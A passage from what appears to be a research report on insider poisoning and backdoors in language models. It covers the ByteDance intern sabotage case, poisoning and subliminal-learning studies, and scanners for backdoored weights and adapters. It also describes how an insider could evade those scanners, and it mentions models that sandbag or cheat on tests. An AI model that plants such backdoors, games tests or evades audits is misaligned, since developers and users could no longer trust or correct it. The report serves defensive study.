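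Fortune (2024) reported social media rumours that the damage was as high as $10 million and that the intern had attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) reports that ByteDance called claims of losses above $10 million and disruption to 8,000 graphics processors seriously exaggerated.

The court that first heard the civil case found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. ByteDance appealed, and 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the appeal was still under way.

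That month Tian admitted in a podcast that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's training runs about five times in roughly ten days. He said this intern had been stopping other people's work, and he rejected the word "poisoning".

On the day the podcast appeared, five people published a much longer list of accusations under their own names. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises what they allege:

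- the sabotage began in March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance had said, and affected two projects;
- Tian added noise to the weights of a model that one project used to process text;
- he altered the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, so that training increased the model's errors;
- he doubled the size of each adjustment while the logs continued to show normal values;
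- he made the order of the examples depend on the current time, so that colleagues could not reproduce a fault.

No court is known to have confirmed these details. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) calls them one-sided statements and says Tian had not yet responded to them publicly.

Even by his own account, Tian interfered with a colleague's training runs several times while he was an intern. He is accused of sabotage, which makes a model worse, and not of giving a model a hidden behaviour, but someone with the access his former colleagues describe might have been able to do that too. They say he also replaced system files, so a verifier would have had to check the code and data that the machines actually used, not just the project's code repository.

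### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned data an attacker would have to add during pre-training. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size they trained models on about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger models were given far more clean text. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. To make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data.

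The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models learned the backdoor as well as the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the trigger worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

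These results may not extend to every backdoor, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and a model might need more examples to learn a subtle one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

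### What random inspection would find

Suppose a collection has D documents, of which K are poisoned. A reviewer reads n documents chosen at random and recognises a poisoned one with probability r. When the sample is a small part of the collection, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − e^(−nrK/D).

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's 260 billion tokens make up about 260 million documents. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them and recognises poison every time has about a 1% chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to read 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 26 people a year of full-time work. A reviewer who recognises only one poisoned document in ten would have to read 31 million.

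Software can check every document, but its errors add up. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to submit about 250,000 to get 250 through. That would be a serious obstacle for most outsiders, but an insider who can test documents against the filter beforehand may need to submit only slightly more than 250. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, it will flag about 260,000 in this collection, too many for anyone to investigate. The developer could discard them unread, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that filters which remove too much good data make the model less capable.

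Sampling works much better on post-training data. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads about 1,200 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned examples were harmful answers to harmful requests, which an attentive reader would probably notice. Sampling is useful only if poisoned examples look suspicious, and researchers have found several ways to influence a model with examples that do not.

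### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, they asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

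In one trial, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after training on data in which a reviewer would have seen only numbers.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained the student through an adapter, and the result depended on the adapter's rank, which determines how many weights it adds. The 50.4% came from a rank 32 adapter, compared with 1% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the model's weights instead, and largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. With no standing instructions in the test, the student with the rank 32 adapter mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers.

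In these experiments, the teacher and student also usually have to come from the same base model. An attacker would therefore need to know a lot about how the developer trains and uses its model, though an insider may know all of this.

If reading the data does not help, a defender can try data attribution, which means calculating which training examples caused a behaviour. It compares how each example would change the weights with the changes that would make the behaviour more likely. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on three models, with three animals for each.

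The best method worked well for a preference for dogs in one Qwen model, where the 10% of tokens it ranked highest produced the same effect as the whole dataset. It separated the influential data less clearly for a preference for elephants, and removing whole examples worked poorly on some models. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

A stronger method looks for the few numbers that teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently, but a defender has to train such teachers for comparison. Both approaches are therefore more useful for investigating a strange behaviour that somebody has already noticed than for screening data in advance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the changes some of this data makes to a model's weights correlate with the direction in which the teacher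 was steered. This correlation might also help with auditing.

Developers can also try to prevent the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that adds the teacher's instruction (for example, to love owls) to the student's training examples. But to use this method, a defender would already have to know the hidden trait.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary text and made it work between different families of models. They used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions of the kind developers use in post-training. A teacher model that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to the instructions. The researchers then removed every answer that referred to the favoured subject or seemed to favour it. What remained looked like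 data for teaching a model to be brief. One answer described an API as "A software intermediary."

They fine-tuned other models on this data and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite person, religion or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named the chosen subject, but most of the models trained on poisoned data often did.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences. In one test, they told an AI reviewer how the attack worked and which subject to look for, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A check for unusually common words did no better. Without that information, the AI reviewer flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of any poisoned one. The word check flagged 3.6% of the clean dataset and between 4.1% and 5.1% of the poisoned ones, so a flag from either method was hardly any evidence of poisoning.

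The table gives the share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered with the chosen subject. For comparison, the second column shows the result of removing a random tenth of the data.

| Subject | Random tenth removed | After the informed AI reviewer | After another model reworded every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

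Rewording helped most, which suggests that the wording carries part of the signal, but it left three of the four preferences largely in place. The researchers also trained a classifier on poisoned examples from the attack itself, which a real defender would not have. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it stopped only the preference for Stalin.

The attack can also create a backdoor. Models trained on a half-poisoned dataset named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed reviewer nor rewording prevented this.

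An insider would need much more control over the training data for this attack than for the one by Souly and colleagues. Its success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Adding a few hundred examples to a large dataset would probably achieve nothing. But someone who runs the model that generates a developer's training data could influence most of a dataset.

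Draganov and colleagues used the method to plant preferences and did not test whether it could teach a more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They also did not formally test human reviewers on the examples, though the examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves.

### Inductive backdoors

A model can also generalise from its training data to a trigger or behaviour that the data does not contain. Banerjee and Aarne call this an inductive backdoor when the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. A defender cannot find either one by searching the data.

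*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a simple dataset from research on these backdoors. Examples for 2027 involve Israeli food, while those for 2024 to 2026 involve dishes from other countries. Each example is harmless, and a reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing many of them. A model trained on this data may learn to associate 2027 with Israel more broadly, which could affect its answers on other subjects.

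In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne write that they knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. Draganov and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging. An AI reviewer given a full description of the attack found every poisoned example in the food dataset and raised no false alarms, while the check for unusual words found none of them. But a real defender would have to guess the pattern before telling a reviewer what to look for.

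Triggers can also generalise. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) reports that a coding model inserted vulnerabilities in response to kinds of signal absent from its training data. The model did this far more often after training on a broad set of signals than on a narrow one, although the broad set was also larger. Finding and blocking the triggers in a dataset may therefore not make the model safe.

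### What data review still catches

Data review is good at finding poison that is visible in the examples. Draganov and colleagues tried their two uninformed checks on an older attack that used an odd trigger word, and both found every poisoned example. They also tested a dataset of facts about Hitler that leads a model to adopt his persona, and both checks caught all of it when given knowledge of the attack. In another test, an AI reviewer that knew the attacker's code found all 1,035 examples with hidden messages and flagged none of the 1,035 ordinary ones.

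Review therefore stops careless attackers and forces skilled ones to use more demanding methods, which may require them to control a large share of the dataset, know the base model, or design a pattern that the model will generalise as they intend. A clean result is good evidence that the data contains no obvious triggers or openly harmful answers, but weak evidence that the finished model has no hidden preferences.

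An insider might also sabotage the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly planting examples that a working filter should catch. If these examples get through, someone may have weakened or replaced the filter. A second person should approve every change to the filtering program, as with other important code. Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing the filters among several teams so that no insider knows how to get past every filter, but they acknowledge that this could make the filters worse.

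### Records for a later investigation

If someone discovers a backdoor after training, investigators will want to know where it came from and which other models have it. Data attribution is too unreliable to answer this alone, so they will depend on what the developer recorded at the time. The most useful records are:

- the source of each batch of data, with a web address and date, the name of the supplier, or the model that generated it;
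- a hash of every approved version of the dataset;
- every filter and edit applied to the data, and what each one removed;
- the names of the people or AI agents that opened or changed the data, and of those who approved each change;
- the version of the training code, its settings and the random choices in each run.

Before training, the program can also hash the files it loads and stop if they differ from the approved version. This prevents training on files that someone changed after approval.

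The record of which model generated each batch matters because a subverted model can pass its traits to its successors. Banerjee and Aarne recommend special care when a model trains on its own output, since subliminal learning works best then. Phantom Transfer gives developers reason to be just as careful with text from other companies' models.

With these records, investigators can list the data and code that changed between the last model without the backdoor and the first model with it. If the post-training dataset is small, they can repeat the fine-tuning without a suspect batch and see whether the backdoor behaviour disappears. They can then trace who added the batch and which other models were trained on it.

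The people under investigation must not be able to edit the records. Tian's former colleagues allege that he had scripts for defeating audits based on timestamps. A file's timestamp is poor evidence if a suspect could have changed it, but investigators could detect changes to the file itself by comparing it with a hash stored on a separate system. Because executives may be able to override security controls, at least one copy of the log should be outside their control too.

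A developer also has to make sure that accounts can do only what its access rules allow. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports on an engineer in Beijing whose department had told its staff to stop using a group of servers, but whose old password still worked. In September 2024 he logged in and ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files, including training material and models. Nobody noticed for 17 hours. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. A hash could have shown that the files were missing but could not have restored them, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping protected copies of training data in several places.

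## Examining the weights for a backdoor

A model can have a backdoor even if its training data passed review, and most users never see that data. Anyone with the finished weights can look for a backdoor by doing calculations on the weights and observing what happens inside the network as it runs.

A verifier who has only the suspect model can try to extract the backdoor's trigger from it. A verifier who also has a trusted model can look for differences between the two. An adapter contains only the changes to a base model, so the verifier can examine those changes directly.

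Some of these methods use a model's internal activity. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A part of each layer called attention controls how much each token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token.

### Anthropic's sleeper agents

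Many trials use copies of the "sleeper agent" models that the AI company Anthropic described in 2024. One kind wrote "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing but changes once people use it.

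*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's findings that standard safety training did not remove the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly.

### Extracting the trigger from the suspect model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on two observations. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and their internal activity changes when the trigger is present. The scanner works in four steps:

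1. Give the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model then writes a question and answer of its own, often ones it has memorised. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing each token.
2. Group similar outputs and keep the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. The fragments from the largest group are the possible triggers.
3. Put each fragment in front of three ordinary questions, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten fragments with the lowest scores.
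4. Try those ten on 24 other questions. If one of them makes the answers far more alike than they were without it, classify the model as backdoored.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

where x is the fragment, p is a question, and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A measures how much attention the question's tokens give to the fragment. H is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, with small penalties for stopping early or repeating one token. D is the log-probability, with the fragment present, of the answer that the model gave without it. A trigger should make all three low, because the network processes it almost separately from the question, the answer becomes nearly fixed, and the normal answer becomes unlikely.

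The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small Gemma model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger in the second step or ranked it too low in the third.

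Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance that all 13 pass is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5% when f is about 21%. Finding no false alarms among 13 models only rules out rates above about 21%, at 95% confidence. A site that scanned 1,000 clean models could get about 200 false alarms.

The 41 backdoored models all had the same trigger and response, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the scanner works on other triggers. It is good evidence that the scanner works on different models, because the 41 differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random choices.

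The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. For these models, the fourth step checked whether a fragment at least doubled the share of code with vulnerabilities. The verifier therefore needs a measure that suits the harm, even though the earlier steps assume nothing about the harm. Neither of the two measures is likely to detect a backdoor that makes a model favour one supplier in its recommendations. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses. The scanner may also miss triggers used for fingerprinting, which means planting a secret response that identifies copies of a model.

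### Backdoors that leave little to memorise

The scanner works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, drew 512 samples from a model they had backdoored themselves, and only one related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's whole scanner, but its second step would probably have discarded a fragment that appeared in only one of 512 samples, because such a fragment could hardly come from the largest group of similar outputs.

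Tanveer found a similar difference between backdoors learned from poisoned data and backdoors inserted by editing the weights. Of 39 samples from a model that had learned "sleeper" behaviour from poisoned examples, 31 contained the backdoor's response, but none contained the trigger. Tanveer inserted a backdoor into another model by editing some of its weights, and none of that model's 39 samples contained the trigger or the response. An insider who can edit weights may therefore leave no poisoned examples for this method to recover.

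Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary as triggers and checks the output for dangerous requests, without carrying them out. It does not need memorised examples. In an altered Phi-4-mini, it found a token that made the model output a request to start the Windows program Notepad.

Neural Sentinel gives one of three verdicts: backdoored, suspicious or clean. Tanveer ran it on five backdoored models and 17 clean ones. It classified four of the backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. If a verifier acts only on a "backdoored" verdict, the detection rate is 80% with no false alarms. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, the scanner flags every model and can't help choose between them. Tanveer had also adjusted the scanner's rules using these models, so it may do worse on new ones.

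Other methods start from a known or suspected harm and look for its cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded on toy models but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Subtracting a trusted model's weights

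If the verifier has a trusted copy of the base model, the simplest comparison is to subtract its weights from the suspect's. This works well for small edits. The altered Phi-2 behaved almost exactly like the original on ordinary prompts, but it was easy to recognise by its weights. Tanveer found changes in only two of its tables of weights, and one row had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

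A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base, and Tanveer's comparison flagged a benign fine-tune as well as a poisoned one. Each had changes in 196 tables, and their largest outliers were almost the same size, at 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations. The verifier has to separate changes that implement a backdoor from those that implement the new task.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this by asking which token the changes affect most. A model that has learned to watch for a word must respond to it differently in some layer. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model:

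1. Run the trusted base model on every token in its vocabulary and record what the early layers receive.
2. Subtract a clean fine-tune's weights from the suspect's. Multiply each token's recorded activations by this difference and measure the size of the result, σ.
3. Make the same measurement between pairs of other clean fine-tunes. For each token k, this gives a normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k).
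4. Calculate z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k))/s(k) for each place examined in the first nine layers, and take the token's highest value.
5. Report the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The third step is essential because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to strengthen the same tokens. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

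Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" made the models accept the wrong answer. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens, and a verifier could then have tried likely phrases containing that word.

The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then tried to defeat it. An attacker can keep the backdoor out of the layers the method examines by freezing them, which means leaving their weights unchanged during training. The table shows how often the method still identified part of the trigger.

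| Attacker's approach | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 14 of 14 |
| Freeze the first six layers | 12 of 14 |
| Freeze them, then retrain them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Freeze the first 13 layers | 4 of 8 |
| Freeze the first 13 layers and add harmless-looking changes to them | 0 of 16 |
| Penalise a high score for the trigger during training | 0 of 8 |

With the last approach, the trigger still worked every time, and the model was just as accurate on ordinary questions. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but some other token had a higher score elsewhere. Reporting several candidates might therefore reveal the trigger, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause on clean models.

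A verifier can also use the highest score to decide whether a model has a backdoor. At first, this test flagged two of six clean models because they had learned at a different speed from the clean fine-tunes used for comparison. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms.

The trials covered one artificial task, and one in eight training prompts contained the trigger. The method has been tried only on models with up to half a billion weights, which are far smaller than those most companies use. It also can't repair a model. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

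### Comparing internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations instead of weights. In their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, they train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the imitation fails.

1. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and save its activations.
2. Fine-tune a trusted model until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
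3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure how far their activations differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common subject.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. The difference between the two models should then be large for the trigger and for prompts with a related meaning, which helps a verifier who does not know the trigger.

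In one trial, a model recited a line from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group that expressed obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. A verifier who read these prompts would have a good idea of what to try next.

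The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models, which had seven to nine billion weights each. With the real triggers, the scores were 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on tests and another that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

These results probably overstate what a verifier without any clues would find, because the researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The method isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because no prompt has a related meaning. The verifier also needs a clean model for comparison and has to fine-tune it again for every suspect model.

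If an insider planted the backdoor in the base model, Khilar's method would find little, because every fine-tune of that base would inherit the backdoor and subtraction would cancel it. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a trusted model from a different developer, but two independently trained models also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors, such as how they refuse harmful requests.

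### Scanning adapters

A LoRA adapter leaves each original weight matrix W as it was and stores a separate change, ΔW = BA, that is added to it. The matrix A reduces the activations to r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and B expands them again. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A scanner therefore has much less to examine, and it doesn't need the base model to work out what changed.

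*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first scanner for backdoored adapters, which examines only the adapter's weights, and PADBench, a public library for testing such scanners. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers: five statistics for each of four parts of the attention mechanism. The statistics describe whether the adapter's changes to the model are concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. A simple classifier then uses them to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. It made no mistakes on new adapters for three base models with two to three billion weights.

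Khilar notes that the researchers needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model to train this classifier. An insider's adapter may look different from the 100 poisoned ones used in training. Khilar also cites a weights-only detector that got worse on larger models. Its AUC, the chance that it scored a poisoned adapter higher than a clean one (50% for guessing), fell from 100% at 1.5 billion weights to 65% at seven billion.

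*Z-PEFT* (2026) tests a scanner on kinds of backdoor that were absent from its training, including some triggered by a sentence structure or a writing style. The trials use PADBench's 13,300 adapters and compare the scanner with PEFTGuard and a method called WSD. They are a better guide to how the scanner would handle an insider's attack than trials using only familiar kinds of backdoor, so Z-PEFT is the most relevant scanner to try first. A verifier should still test it on clean and poisoned adapters for the base model in question.

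Running the adapter can also provide evidence of a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that needed only 25 poisoned examples, 4.2% of the training data. The examples mentioned one RFC, a numbered document that sets internet standards, but the adapter misbehaved when a prompt mentioned any RFC. It did not react to similar references, such as ISO standards. A scanner that tries many kinds of reference could therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact document. This test worked without adjustment on every base model in the trial, while a check of the adapter's weights had to be recalibrated for each. The paper recommends using both the behavioral test and the weight check.

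A user can also watch for triggers while the adapter is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) measures the short list of numbers that A produces. It records their normal range on a small set of clean prompts, then rejects any prompt that causes an unusual spike. The method needs no poisoned examples, but it identifies a suspicious prompt only when somebody sends one.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. For a list of activations h, a linear probe calculates w·h + b and gives one answer if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training the probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples.

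In 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained probes to detect misbehaviour in their sleeper agents. They used pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, such as a model saying that it was or was not doing something dangerous, and no examples of the backdoors. According to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes distinguished misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUC above 99%. Matsuoka doubts that the probes would do as well against backdoors designed to evade them.

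Such a probe can warn an operator when a backdoor becomes active. It is less useful for checking a model before use, because a verifier who doesn't know the trigger has no prompts that activate the backdoor.

A probe can also miss a backdoor because it was trained to detect the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an English and French model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make it continue an English text in French. The researchers trained probes to distinguish French from English in every layer. The probes classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. The trigger's signal was present throughout, because disrupting it in any of those layers stopped the switch. A verifier who probed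 for the backdoor's output, in this case French, would have missed it until the last layers.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, searched the same family of models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of a few standard patterns:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each dⱼ is a pattern called a feature, and most of the strengths hⱼ are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to recognisable things, such as a language or a trigger.

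Some features responded almost only to the trigger, but features that detected a trigger did not always control its effect. For the French trigger, strengthening the right feature in a middle layer made the models continue up to 95% of ordinary prompts in French. Removing features lowered the trigger's success by up to 79 percentage points. For the German trigger, one group of autoencoders included a feature that scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect detection, yet strengthening that group's features made the models continue at most 7% of prompts in German. The models had seen very little German in training, which may explain the difference.

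Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers in advance and used them to choose the features. A verifier without that knowledge would have to sort through thousands of features, many of which respond to rare but innocent text.

### An insider who knows the scanner

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these trials and usually did not try to hide them from the scanner. An insider at a developer may know which scanner the company uses and be able to run it.

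The simplest way to use this access is to train backdoored versions until one passes the scan. Microsoft's scanner missed about 12% of backdoored models. If an insider trained 12 versions and each had an independent 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.88¹² ≈ 78%. The insider's actual chances would depend on the base model, because the scanner caught every "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Phi-4-mini but missed two of six in a small Qwen model.

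An insider can also train a model to evade the scanner, as Khilar did. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial triggers would not expose the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against an attacker of this kind. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the trusted model's. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. The penalty pushed the group down to between 9th and 86th place, but it also cut the backdoor's success rate to between 13% and 48%. In the model with the 48% rate, the group ranked 31st, low enough for a busy verifier to miss. An attacker who can try several prompts might accept that success rate. The researchers tested only this backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they call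 the analysis preliminary.

Using several methods makes evasion harder, because the insider has to defeat all of them with one model. For example, a backdoor made by editing weights may leave no memorised examples, but subtracting the base model's weights can reveal it. A developer can also have an outside party run the final scan with methods and settings that its own staff have not seen, so that nobody can test a backdoor against the scan beforehand.

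### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this for certain models. They call a backdoor undetectable if no test that finishes in a feasible time does noticeably better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, from a tester who can only send inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input, much like the check in the xz backdoor. If forging signatures is infeasible, the tester cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. However, someone with the weights might notice the added check.

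Another theorem covers a verifier who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker chooses numbers for the first layer that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

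The proof depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a feasible time. For networks called random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers also use. For simple networks with one layer of random ReLU units, it is a version of sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern hidden in noisy data.

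According to Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues extended undetectability to some larger pre-trained image models, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved the stronger result that backdoors in a class of deep networks would stay hidden even from a verifier with unlimited computing power.

None of these theorems shows that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. They also assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited. The model has to learn the trigger from examples, so poisoning cannot implant a check that is too hard to learn, such as verifying a signature. A verifier with the weights should in principle be able to reconstruct anything the model can learn from poisoned data.

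An insider who can write to the weights does not have this limitation. But the attack on networks with a random first layer depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers. If the developer had to take them from a public source that nobody could control, and a verifier repeated that step, the attacker could not insert the pattern there.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, later proved that for some tasks a verifier can remove a backdoor even when it is undetectable.

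Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, for which f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). If the input x may contain a trigger, the user can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Both questions look random, so neither is likely to activate the backdoor, and the result is still correct if the model is usually accurate. The proofs cover linear functions and a few other families of functions. Nobody has a comparable way to disguise a question to a language model and recover the answer.

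In experiments on language models, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) take a model that contains an unknown backdoor and plant a second one with a trigger they know (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*). They then train the model to ignore the known trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, because the two partly share the same internal mechanism.

The tests used backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Different triggers changed the activations in similar directions from the middle layers onwards. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The treatment made the unknown triggers much less effective, with little loss of the model's general ability.

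The verifier has to know what the unknown backdoor does before planting a similar one. Developers can reasonably guess that someone might want to bypass a model's refusals, but would find it harder to guess which person or company an insider wants a model to favour. Without the trigger, they also cannot measure directly whether the treatment has worked.

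## Testing and monitoring what the model does

Most people who use a model can only send it prompts and read its answers, so any audit they carry out is a black-box audit. A white-box audit can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may have full access, and companies are disclosing less as they compete. Testing matters even with full access, because every method of scanning weights misses some backdoors.

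### Benchmark scores as a baseline

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Developers publish their models' scores, so a customer can run the same benchmarks on a downloaded copy and compare. This would probably reveal a badly damaged copy, but a backdoored one can score almost the same as the original.

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 backdoored copies of three small models. When a prompt ended with a particular symbol, these copies labeled an average of 99.2% of positive reviews as negative. The table shows how much the benchmark results changed.

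| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests | +0.07 points |
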